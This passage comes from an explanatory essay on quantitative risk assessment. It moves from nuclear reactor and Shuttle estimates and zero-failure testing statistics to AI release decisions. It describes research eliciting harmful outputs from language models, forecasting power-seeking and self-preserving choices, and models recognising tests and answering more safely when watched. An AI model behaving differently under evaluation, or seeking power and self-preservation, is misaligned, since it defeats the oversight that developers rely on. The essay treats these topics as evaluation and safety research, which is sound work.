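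The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes how the accident restored the study's reputation. The accident supported only the study's ranking. A single core melt could not confirm a frequency of 1 in 20,000, and if anything it made such a low figure harder to believe.

The ranking also had gaps. The team had judged that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk, but the reviewers were not convinced. *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous review of Thomas Wellock's history of nuclear risk assessment, describes how in March 1975 workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to search for air leaks and set fire to foam rubber around the control cables. The reactors survived. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off all power to the Fukushima plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down.

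### The prediction beside the accidents

How well the prediction matches experience depends on what one counts. The table uses rounded totals of commercial operation up to early 2011, just after the Fukushima accident.

| Count | Core melts | Reactor-years | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States only | 1 | 3,600 | 1 in 3,600 |
| World, by accident | 3 | 14,500 | 1 in 4,800 |
| World, by reactor | 5 | 14,500 | 1 in 2,900 |
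| Predicted in 1975 | | | 1 in 20,000 |

All three observed rates are several times the prediction and lie close to the upper end of its stated range. They suggest that the prediction was too low, but do not settle by how much. The evidence is weaker than it looks because, if the predicted rate of 1 in 20,000 were correct, the chance of at least one core melt in 3,600 reactor-years would still be about one in six. If core melts worldwide are counted by accident, the chance of three or more would be about 4 percent. The rates are harder to reconcile with the view that the prediction was 12 times too high, since the chance of even the one American core melt would then have been about 2 percent.

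Defenders of the study can object to the world counts because Rasmussen analysed American water-cooled reactors, and the third accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, involved a Soviet design that no American utility used. The three Fukushima reactors shared one cause, so counting them separately overstates the independent evidence. But a narrow definition also leaves out failures. Fuel melted in 1966 at Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor near Detroit, but the study left this out of its record of 200 reactor-years without a melt.

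The observed rate also depends on when the count ends. It is high if the count ends right after an accident, but by 2026 the world had accumulated some 20,000 reactor-years, with no further core melt. Owners also changed their plants because of the study. It had identified a faulty arrangement of check valves as the largest contributor to core melts in one type of reactor, and owners had dealt with it by 1978. Later experience therefore comes from somewhat safer reactors than the ones the study assessed.

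### The Space Shuttle

The gap was far wider for the Space Shuttle. After *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, collected estimates of how likely NASA was to lose a Shuttle and its crew on a given flight. Working engineers estimated roughly 1 in 100, and managers as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

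NASA ended the Shuttle programme in 2011 after losing two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. At a constant risk of 1 in 100, the working engineers' estimate, the probability of two or more losses would be 39 percent. At the official estimate of 1 in 100,000, it would be about one in a million. NASA had made little use of fault trees with probabilities for the Shuttle before *Challenger*, so the case provides little evidence about that method, but it does show that an official figure can differ widely from the judgment of the people who work on the machine.

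NASA's safety analysts later used a modern model and three decades of flight data to reconstruct the shuttle's risk in each period. They put the risk of losing an early flight at roughly 1 in 10, so even the engineers had underestimated it by a factor of about ten. If the reconstruction is right, the chance that all 24 flights before the *Challenger* accident would be safe was about 8 percent. The risk hardly fell during those flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It dropped in steps only after the redesigns that followed the accidents.

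### Parts with no operating history

Analysts of new reactor designs still face thin failure records for individual parts. If a new valve resembles one in service, they can use the old valve's record as the prior in Bayes' theorem, but with less weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old valve failed 10 times in 5,000 demands. An analyst who thinks the two valves are only loosely alike might treat this as 1 failure in 500 demands. The rate is still 2 in 1,000, but it carries a tenth of the weight. If the new valve then fails 3 times in 500 tests, the estimate rises to 4 in 1,000. With the old record at full weight, it would have risen only to about 2.4 in 1,000.

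When no similar part exists, analysts rely on physical models, tests and specialists' judgment. Lewis and colleagues accepted such judgments for single steps if the specialists had experience with that kind of event. They asked for extra caution where there was no experience, as with the bursting of a reactor's steel pressure vessel.

A small change to a mature machine can also invalidate its failure record. *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety* (Wortman and Kee, 2022) describes an unplanned shutdown at the South Texas nuclear plant in December 1995. Three of the 57 control rods stopped just short of the bottom of the core, all in fuel assemblies of a new design. The rods had passed their usual drop test after refuelling. Engineers found that fuel assemblies already used in the reactor were becoming prone to buckling. No risk assessment of the plant could have included this problem,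 because nobody knew of it. The reactor still shut down safely because the designers had given the rods more stopping power than they needed.

### Scenarios counted as zero

The South Texas case is an instance of the completeness problem. The probability of harm has two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm by a listed scenario) + P(harm only by an unlisted one)

An analyst who adds up the risks of the listed scenarios and reports the sum as the total risk assumes that unlisted scenarios add none. The sum therefore tends to be a lower bound, but it is certain to be one only if the listed risks are not overestimated. Wortman and Kee argue that quantitative assessment always gives optimistic results, because no one can compute the probability of a failure that is still undiscovered. But the cautious assumptions that Lewis and colleagues found in the reactor study could have outweighed its omissions.

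Rasmussen's team conceded that they could not prove their list of possible accidents was complete. They argued that they had located every significant source of radioactivity in a plant, that even an unlisted accident would have to melt the fuel to cause a large release, and that they understood the physics of melting. This argument narrowed the search, but they still underrated earthquakes.

A general-purpose AI model has no such bottleneck, since help with a cyberattack and help with a pathogen cause harm by entirely different routes. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on concluded that many current AI risk models may give only lower bounds, because each covers a small selection of scenarios. There is also no agreed test of when a selection is large enough. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that is meant to make the search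 more systematic by going through a model's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting and areas of impact in turn. The method makes gaps easier to notice but cannot show that none remain.

Jackson and colleagues consider lower bounds useful for comparing safeguards but poorly suited to showing that a risk is below a threshold. For instance, if the analyst had forgotten that someone might steal the weights in the invented release from the fault-tree example, the estimate for serious harm under general access would be 3 in 100,000 a year instead of 1.3 in 10,000. If the developer's limit were 1 in 10,000, the model would pass by mistake.

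If the limit were 1 in 100,000, however, even the incomplete estimate would exceed it, and adding the missing scenarios could not lower the estimate. A lower bound can therefore justify blocking a release but not approving one. When calculating this bound, the developer should use the lowest defensible value for each step, so that nobody can attribute the result to exaggerated inputs.

Ranking safeguards is less reliable. Halving the filter's failure probability removes the same absolute amount of risk whether or not the analysis includes theft, so the analyst can still compare the filter with the other safeguards against misuse. But if theft is left out, securing the weights would appear to achieve nothing, when it actually helps most. The ranking of release options could also mislead, since limiting access to selected partners would appear to cut the risk by 90% instead of 20%. Jackson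 and colleagues suggest running several models with different assumptions and looking for agreement on which measures help most, though agreement is reassuring only if the models don't all leave out the same scenario.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Reactor analysts lacked data on core melts, but they had years of records for pumps and valves. An AI developer has comparable data for a few parts of its system. For example, it can send a million test requests through an output filter in a short time, more than any pump manufacturer could test. It has much less data on the steps that involve attackers, and nothing comparable for a model that might act against its developer's intentions.

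The larger difference is that reactor designs stay in use longer than frontier models. American reactors ran for decades, so engineers could correct a 1975 estimate after the 1979 accident and apply the correction to many of the same plants. The NRC's critics also had three years to find faults in the study. A frontier model may go out of use before anyone has checked the risk estimate made for its release. The nuclear record is therefore better evidence for using fault trees early than for trusting their first results.

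For misuse that has to get past safeguards the developer can test, analysts are in a position similar to that of 1975, with usable data for some steps and large gaps in others. For loss of control, their position is closer to that of 1957, when analysts estimated the possible damage but gave no probability. Where data were too few, Lewis and colleagues recommended mapping the accident sequences, giving bounds where possible and putting no number on the rest.

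Frank von Hippel, one of the reviewers, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone had shown. His doubt applies even more strongly to an AI developer, who has fewer component records and a design that keeps changing.

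## What tests without a failure can show

Even a test with a million requests may produce none of the worst kinds of output. As with the hundred healthy mice in Kaplan's example, a test without failures sets an upper limit on the failure rate, and the larger the test, the lower that limit.

### The rule of three

Suppose each trial fails with the same unknown probability p, and the outcome of one trial does not affect another. The probability that n trials in a row succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the luckier a clean run would be. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

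(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Ma found no generator failures in 597 emergency starts, so the rule gives an upper bound of 5 failures per thousand starts, more than twice the industry mean.

A developer who wants to bound the failure rate at one in a million needs about three million trials without a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models process billions of queries a day, while test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands. At one billion queries a day, a bound of one in a million still allows a thousand failures daily.

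| Clean trials | 95 percent upper bound | Failures a day that the bound allows at a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The last column gives upper limits, so the true number of failures could be far lower, but a test without failures is not enough to show that. If one trial fails, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 4.7 million trials to support the same claim.

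The 95 percent describes the test procedure. Software with a failure rate above the bound would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing every test, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. The probability that the failure rate is below the bound need not be 95 percent, because it also depends on what the assessor believed before the test.

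The rule requires trials that are independent and representative. Trials are representative when each kind of request appears as often as it does in real use. Three million questions about cooking would provide almost no evidence about how a model responds to requests for help with a cyberattack.

### How much the prior matters

In the Bayesian version, the assessor starts with a prior for p and updates it with the test results. A common choice is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. The parameters a and b act roughly like failures and successes that the assessor has already seen. After n clean trials, b becomes b + n, and the mean estimate of the failure probability is

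a / (a + b + n)

The Jeffreys prior sets both a and b to 1/2. Harold Jeffreys derived it from a rule that gives consistent answers whether the analyst works with p or a transformation of p, such as its logarithm. With no failures in n trials, the estimate of p has a mean of 0.5/(n + 1) and a 95 percent upper bound of about 1.9/n. After three million clean trials, the mean is about 0.17 in a million and the bound is about 0.64 in a million.

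A uniform prior, which treats all values of p as equally likely, sets both parameters to 1. After the same test, its mean is 1 in 3 million, twice as high, and its upper bound is the familiar 3/n. If the test had produced 100 failures, the two means would differ by only half a percent. The prior matters most when there are no failures, because the data then don't set a lower limit on p.

Priors based on real opinions can differ much more. Salako and Zhao use three beta priors with the same mean of 1 in 10,000. The last column below, added here, gives the mean for each after 10,000 tests without a failure.

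| Prior | Initial confidence that p is at most 1 in 10,000 | Mean after 10,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 20,000 | 60 percent | 1 in 15,000 |
| a = 1, b = 10,000 | 63 percent | 1 in 20,000 |
| a = 0.1, b = 1,000 | 83 percent | 1 in 110,000 |

The assessor with a = 0.1 thinks the software is probably close to perfect but might be quite bad. Tests without a failure soon make the bad possibilities unlikely, and the estimate drops elevenfold. After the same tests, this assessor's estimate and that of the assessor with a = 2 differ by a factor of about seven. If a release would be acceptable under one of these priors but not another, the developer has to defend the prior with evidence other than the tests.

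### The limits that engineers found in 1993

Two papers from 1993 examined whether tests could justify the reliability required in aviation. Regulators wanted critical systems on airliners to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure.

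In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to occur.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a clean test says about the future. If software has run for t₀ hours without a failure, and the observer began with no opinion about its failure rate, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

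t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so software that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. An even chance of surviving a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing without failure. A Jeffreys prior for the failure rate puts the even-odds point at three times the length of the test, but this hardly narrows a gap of several orders of magnitude. Anyone who tests for 1,000 hours and claims a median time to failure of a million hours must have believed something close to that before the test.

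Developers usually fix the faults they find, but the improvement slows as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain are hard to find and each add little to the failure rate. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its developers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

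A company's record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If its method has met the target in all n previous products and the observer started with no opinion, the probability that the next product will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, the next product still has a one-in-seven chance of missing the target. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure that resemblance in software.

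Unlike aircraft engineers, AI developers can test much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a month could meet their target after 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. This did not help aircraft engineers, because flight controls receive at least ten inputs a second. An AI model in general use also receives a great many inputs, but its developer can run many copies at once, and a large company could feasibly test it on three million short queries.

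In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit. Cheap computing had by then made much longer tests feasible, and the doubt was now whether the test equipment worked and whether the "oracle", the procedure that decides if an output is correct, could be trusted.

For a language model, the oracle is usually another model that judges the answers. If the judge catches only a share s of bad outputs and misses the rest at random, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(s × n). A judge that catches half of them therefore raises a bound of one in a million to two in a million, which is tolerable. But a judge that never detects one kind of bad output will pass every instance of it, so running more queries will not reveal the mistake.

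When tests cannot support the required claim, Littlewood and Strigini see three options. The owner can leave the system out of service, run it while acknowledging that confidence in it is limited, or accept a less stringent requirement, at least at first. They regard the last as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which nobody should present as a technical finding.

### Assuming the least favourable prior

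Conservative Bayesian inference avoids choosing a full prior when the evidence supports only a few beliefs. The assessor states those beliefs, for example 75 percent confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000. Infinitely many priors fit this statement, and the method reports the result for the one that gives the least support to the claim under assessment. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that this prior is a cautious reading of the evidence and does not describe the assessor's actual beliefs.

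An example in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) starts from that 75 percent. The claim is that the software fails at most once in 10,000 demands. If no test fails, the least favourable prior puts the 75 percent at exactly 1 in 100,000, the worst value that the stated belief allows. It puts the other 25 percent just above 1 in 10,000, where the software misses the target but has the best chance of passing all the tests. Confidence in the claim after n clean tests is then

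0.75(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ / [0.75(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ + 0.25(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ]

About 20,500 clean tests raise it to 95 percent. An assessor who started with only 10 percent confidence would need about 57,000.

The method is conservative only for the claim it is applied to. Salako and Muhammad point out that a different claim, such as that the system will survive the next thousand demands, has a different least favourable prior. The result also depends on the statistical model, and the formula above assumes that the tests are independent.

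### When the tests are not independent

Salako and Zhao relax the assumption that test results are independent by adding a second unknown, the probability that one failure follows another. If this probability is 1, all the tests give the same result. Software that fails slightly more often than once in 10,000 demands then has almost a 99.99 percent chance of passing every test, whether there are a thousand tests or a billion.

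Suppose the assessor in the example thinks there is a 5 percent chance that one failure makes another more likely. The least favourable prior assigns this 5 percent to software that misses the target and passes either all the tests or none.

| Clean tests | Confidence if the tests are certainly independent | Confidence with a 5 percent doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 percent | 75 percent |
| 10,000 | 88 percent | 85 percent |
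| 30,000 | 98 percent | 90 percent |
| 100,000 | over 99.9 percent | 85 percent |
| 300,000 | over 99.9 percent | 43 percent |

The last column falls, despite the larger number of clean tests, because software with a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 should have failed about three times in 300,000 tests. A record with no failures therefore starts to point less to good software and more to a test that cannot detect failures. Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall with all three beta priors described earlier, and concluded that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

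Confidence does not collapse if the software might have no faults at all. In Salako and Zhao's example of a simple reactor protection system, the assessor is 70 percent confident that the software has no faults. With the same 5 percent doubt about dependence, confidence would keep rising but never pass about 93 percent. Salako and Zhao do not extend this exception to self-driving cars, because the cars' software relies on imperfect machine learning, and the case for extending it to frontier models is no stronger.

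They also found that a few isolated failures can eventually leave an assessor more confident than a spotless record would. One reason is that a failure shows the test can produce and detect failures. A developer can get some of the same reassurance by planting known bad outputs among the test results and counting how many the judge catches.

The sharp fall in the table comes from allowing perfect dependence, so the table is not a forecast of what would happen with a real model. The more ordinary danger in practice is that similar queries tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a developer writes 30,000 different requests and has a program produce 100 variants of each. If the variants of a request always succeed or fail together, the three million queries provide only as much evidence as 30,000 independent ones, and the bound is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million. Real variants are unlikely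 to agree so completely, so the correct bound will lie between the two.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A test without failures can provide more information than the number of passes, because some queries may have come much closer to failure than others. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse the same query a thousand times and give a dangerous answer once. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a particular bad behaviour. They measure this probability for each test query and use the highest values to predict the highest probability among the much larger number of queries in deployment.

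For each query with elicitation probability p, they calculate a score that rises with p:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Let ψ(n) be the score that only one query in n exceeds. They assume that, for large n, the scores follow a straight line:

ln(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b

The score of the worst query in n rises linearly with the logarithm of n. The constants a and b come from a least-squares fit to the ten highest scores in the test. The analyst extends the line to the number of queries expected in deployment and converts the resulting score ψ back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). The linear relationship is an assumption drawn from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The upper tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape.

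The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the highest elicitation probability by the same proportion, which is a quarter in this invented example.

| Number of queries | Invented elicitation probability of the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | Test |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴·⁵, about 3 in 100,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻³·⁴, about 4 in 10,000 | Forecast |
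| 1 million | 10⁻²·⁵, about 3 in 1,000 | Forecast |

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking for instructions to make it. They then used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which lack the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

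The researchers could measure very small probabilities because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. Multiplying the probabilities of each successive piece in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence, without waiting for the model to produce it. Most of the misuse results therefore concern a fixed sentence containing the instructions, or a keyword in it, rather than every answer that could help a criminal.

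The forecast of the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the share was 86 percent. Across all settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the remaining 28 percent missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. But the average absolute errors were below 0.02, so the large misses mostly involved tiny probabilities.

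The forecast was too low in 34 percent of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores rather than only the highest, was too low in 72 percent. A developer should therefore treat the forecast as an estimate that is too low about a third of the time, not as an upper bound like 3/n.

The worst query is not the only concern. If each of n queries gets one answer, the chance of at least one bad output is

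1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent. Forecasts of this combined probability, made from 1,000 test queries for deployments of up to 500,000, were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled real answers, usually 100 per query, and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. The average error in forecasting the worst query fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would pick power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions under different instructions. These forecasts were also accurate, but a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does when it acts freely.

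All of this assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries or a small trial with real users can provide a representative sample. They tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion spans six, and nobody has checked whether the fitted line stays straight that far. If a developer hosts the model rather than releasing its weights, it can repeat the fit as real queries arrive and correct the forecast before the volume grows.

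### Measuring a rare answer with fewer samples

If a model gives a bad answer with probability 1 in 10,000, a developer would need to sample 10,000 answers to expect a single bad one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate such small probabilities with far fewer samples. Its measurements also show how much an ordinary test can miss.

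In the first test, five openly available models received 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around refusals. The table compares one answer per request, using the model's most likely wording, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 percent | 99.5 percent |
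| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 percent | 74.0 percent |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 percent | 63.9 percent |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 percent | 27.1 percent |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 percent | 17.9 percent |

The results in the right-hand column depend heavily on the judge, which was a language model. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of requests even if the model never produced a harmful one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. The large differences between the models suggest that false alarms do not explain all of the results, but a developer using this kind of test would have to check the flagged answers.

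To save samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an established method for estimating rare events. They make an unsafe copy of the model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. The copy produces bad outputs often. Each bad output then counts only in proportion to how likely the original model would have been to write it:

estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P_original(xᵢ) / P_copy(xᵢ)

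Here k is the number of sampled answers, and h is 1 if the judge finds answer xᵢ harmful and 0 if it does not. Suppose half the copy's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely than the copy to write each harmful answer. The estimate for the original is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples without a failure would give only an upper bound of 6 in 1,000. The method complements the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, who mostly used fixed sentences because sampling required too much computation.

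Angell and colleagues then had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's probability rose from less than one in a million to 19 percent under the most effective of the 25 wordings. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how likely a harmful answer is when users can phrase the request in many ways.

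Estimates for many wordings were more useful. Angell and colleagues randomly split the 7,725 reworded queries, using 30 percent for evaluation and 70 percent to represent deployment. From the evaluation set, they could reliably predict whether the worst deployment query would exceed various levels of harm. This was easier than making predictions for a real release, because the same request could appear in both sets in different words and the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set.

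The method needs access to the model's weights, which the developer has but an outside tester may not. The experiments used small models that answered a single message without a separate reasoning stage. In an agent run, the model takes many steps, and each can depend on earlier ones. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend the calculation to longer conversations but leave this for later work.

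### Using these estimates for a release decision

The rule of three treats each query as a random draw, but attackers learn from failed attempts. Someone who found the wording that works 19 percent of the time and tried it ten times would have an 88 percent chance of success, however low the average rate was across all queries. Jones and colleagues restricted their misuse tests to attackers who do not adapt, and they list adaptation as one reason deployment queries may differ from test queries.

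For deliberate misuse, a better trial is a skilled person or team that keeps trying for a fixed time. These trials are expensive, so there will be few of them. If ten independent teams all fail, the exact version of the formula gives an upper bound of 26 percent on the share of similar teams that would succeed. Adding a million automated queries would not lower this figure. A developer therefore needs separate estimates for accidental failures in ordinary use and for attacks, and should not treat the huge sample of ordinary use as evidence about attacks.

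**Models that recognise tests.** A diesel generator cannot tell a test from an emergency. A language model might be able to, from artificial wording or an unrealistic setting, and might then answer more safely than it would in real use. This is known as test awareness. If a model recognises a share r of the test queries and never fails on those, only the rest count as evidence, and the upper bound becomes

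3 / [(1 − r) × n]

If the model recognises 90 percent of the test queries as tests (r = 90 percent), three million queries without a failure support an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000,000. If it recognises every test, they support no bound. The developer usually does not know r, and r may be highest for the most dangerous requests, which are often the hardest to make realistic.

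Forecasting and importance sampling do not remove this problem, because both rely on the model's probabilities on the test queries. If recognising a test lowers those probabilities, their estimates will be too low as well. The most direct remedy is to measure the model on queries from real use, such as those of a small group of early users. A developer could also compare results on realistic and obviously artificial versions of the same request. A large difference would be a warning, but finding none would not prove that the model failed to recognise the realistic version as a test.

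**Changed versions.** Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this can make the software. They think confidence in the repair can come only from running the new version for a long time without a failure that the repair caused.

A developer can count evidence from the previous version at a reduced weight, as reactor analysts do with a new valve. If three million clean queries on the previous version count for a tenth, they are worth 300,000, and the new version needs 2.7 million of its own to reach the same bound. But the one-tenth weight isn't based on any measurement. A small change to a filter might justify a higher weight, while a newly trained model with new abilities might justify none.

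Jones and colleagues looked for a keyword or a fixed sentence, and Angell and colleagues relied on a judge's score. Neither group measured whether someone could use the answers to hurt people. Some harmful answers repeat what a search engine would show or contain errors that make them useless, while others might give an attacker the one step they were missing.

A thousand bad outputs a day could therefore mean a thousand rude replies or a thousand sets of instructions for a weapon, and the same bound might be acceptable for rude replies but not for weapon instructions. In the event tree for general access, these tests help estimate how often the safeguards fail. Developers mostly have to ask specialists about the later branches, which depend on attackers and on the people who might stop them.

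## Expert estimates in place of failure rates

Expert elicitation is a structured way to get estimates that tests cannot supply. One example is the 0.4 in the event tree, which is the estimated chance that nobody outside the company stops an attempted crime. Nuclear regulators already use expert elicitation where they have few records. The structure matters because experts who talk until they agree may follow the most confident person on the panel.

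### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) has been used in environmental risk assessment and political science, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. Each expert first studies the same material and makes an estimate alone, with written reasons. The experts then discuss the answers, especially those that are far apart, to share evidence and expose misunderstandings. They don't have to agree or change their minds. Afterwards each expert gives a second estimate in private, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

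For every quantity, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a confidence level, from 50 to 100 percent, that the true value lies between the two limits. This sequence is designed to curb overconfidence. Because experts choose their own confidence levels, analysts have to put the intervals on a common scale, which they can do simply by stretching each side in proportion. In this invented example, three experts estimate the probability that nobody stops the attempt.

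| Expert | Lowest | Highest | Best guess | Confidence | Interval stretched to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 percent | 50 percent | 30 percent | 60 percent | 15 to 60 percent |
| B | 30 percent | 60 percent | 40 percent | 90 percent | 30 to 60 percent |
| C | 50 percent | 90 percent | 80 percent | 75 percent | 44 to 92 percent |

The mean of the best guesses is 50 percent. Suppose the discussion shows that C was thinking of a small clinic with no security staff, while the others had a large hospital in mind. If C then lowers the guess to 50 percent, the mean falls to 40 percent.

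The choice of average matters more for rare events. If three experts put a probability at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the ordinary mean is about 1 in 2,700, the median is 1 in 10,000, and the geometric mean is about 1 in 22,000. Rasmussen's team met this difficulty with its control rods, and asking more experts does not remove it. The organisers should choose the average before they see the answers.

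### Scoring experts on known answers

To check experts, organisers can include questions whose answers they already know or will soon learn. If an expert gives 90 percent intervals for 20 such quantities, about 18 should contain the true value. An expert whose intervals contain only 11 of the true values is overconfident. Very wide intervals would pass this check without being useful, so a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke also scores experts on how narrow their intervals are, and gives more weight to those who do well on both measures.

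For events that either happen or do not, a common measure is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

These scores are little help in judging estimates of rare events. Suppose one expert gives each of 50 possible accidents a probability of 1 in 1,000, another gives each 1 in 100,000, and none of them happens. Both experts get almost perfect scores, although their estimates differ a hundredfold. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 independent cases without an accident to cast serious doubt on the first expert's figure.

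Asking experts about each step of an accident separately is useful because a step that succeeds half the time can give an expert a track record within a few dozen observed cases. But skill at general questions may not carry over to questions about AI and crime. Murray and colleagues gave their experts short calibration exercises and had superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, question their reasoning, but they weighted every expert equally in the final calculation.

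### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

Murray works at SaferAI, a non-profit that published its six-step method in December 2025. The method starts from the probability of an attack without AI and estimates how that probability would change if the attackers had a model of a given ability.

**Choosing scenarios.** A scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For cyber attacks, combining existing lists of each gives 560 scenarios. The analysts drop implausible ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence site, and prefer attacks that are already common or that AI seems likely to help with. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this favours familiar attacks over new ones, such as an AI agent spreading malicious software among self-driving cars. They consider this bias acceptable in a forecast for the next 12 months. It is harder to accept for open weights,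 because they stay in circulation much longer.

**Decomposing them.** Each scenario becomes a product of four factors:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × loss per success

The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of individual steps, as in an event tree. Dividing an attack into finer steps makes it easier to match each step with a particular test and to see which step holds attackers back. But it can also make the estimate less accurate. An expert judging whether a state's hackers would get into a network can draw on everything they know about such break-ins, while a detailed list of routes will always leave some out. Experts may also picture different routes for each step, in which case the combined estimate doesn't match any attack they had in mind.

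The analysts set a baseline by estimating every factor for attackers who get no useful help from AI. They use crime statistics, case studies and incident reports, and a specialist reviews the result. Loss of control has no such baseline because it cannot happen without AI.

An indicator is a measurement used in place of missing data on real attacks. Murray and colleagues consider uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without a model's help, and exercises in which specialists try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Both are more informative than benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), but they are expensive and apply only to the model tested. SaferAI therefore chose benchmarks, which are cheap to run on each new model. It looked for realistic tasks that can be ranked by difficulty, some of which the best models cannot yet solve.

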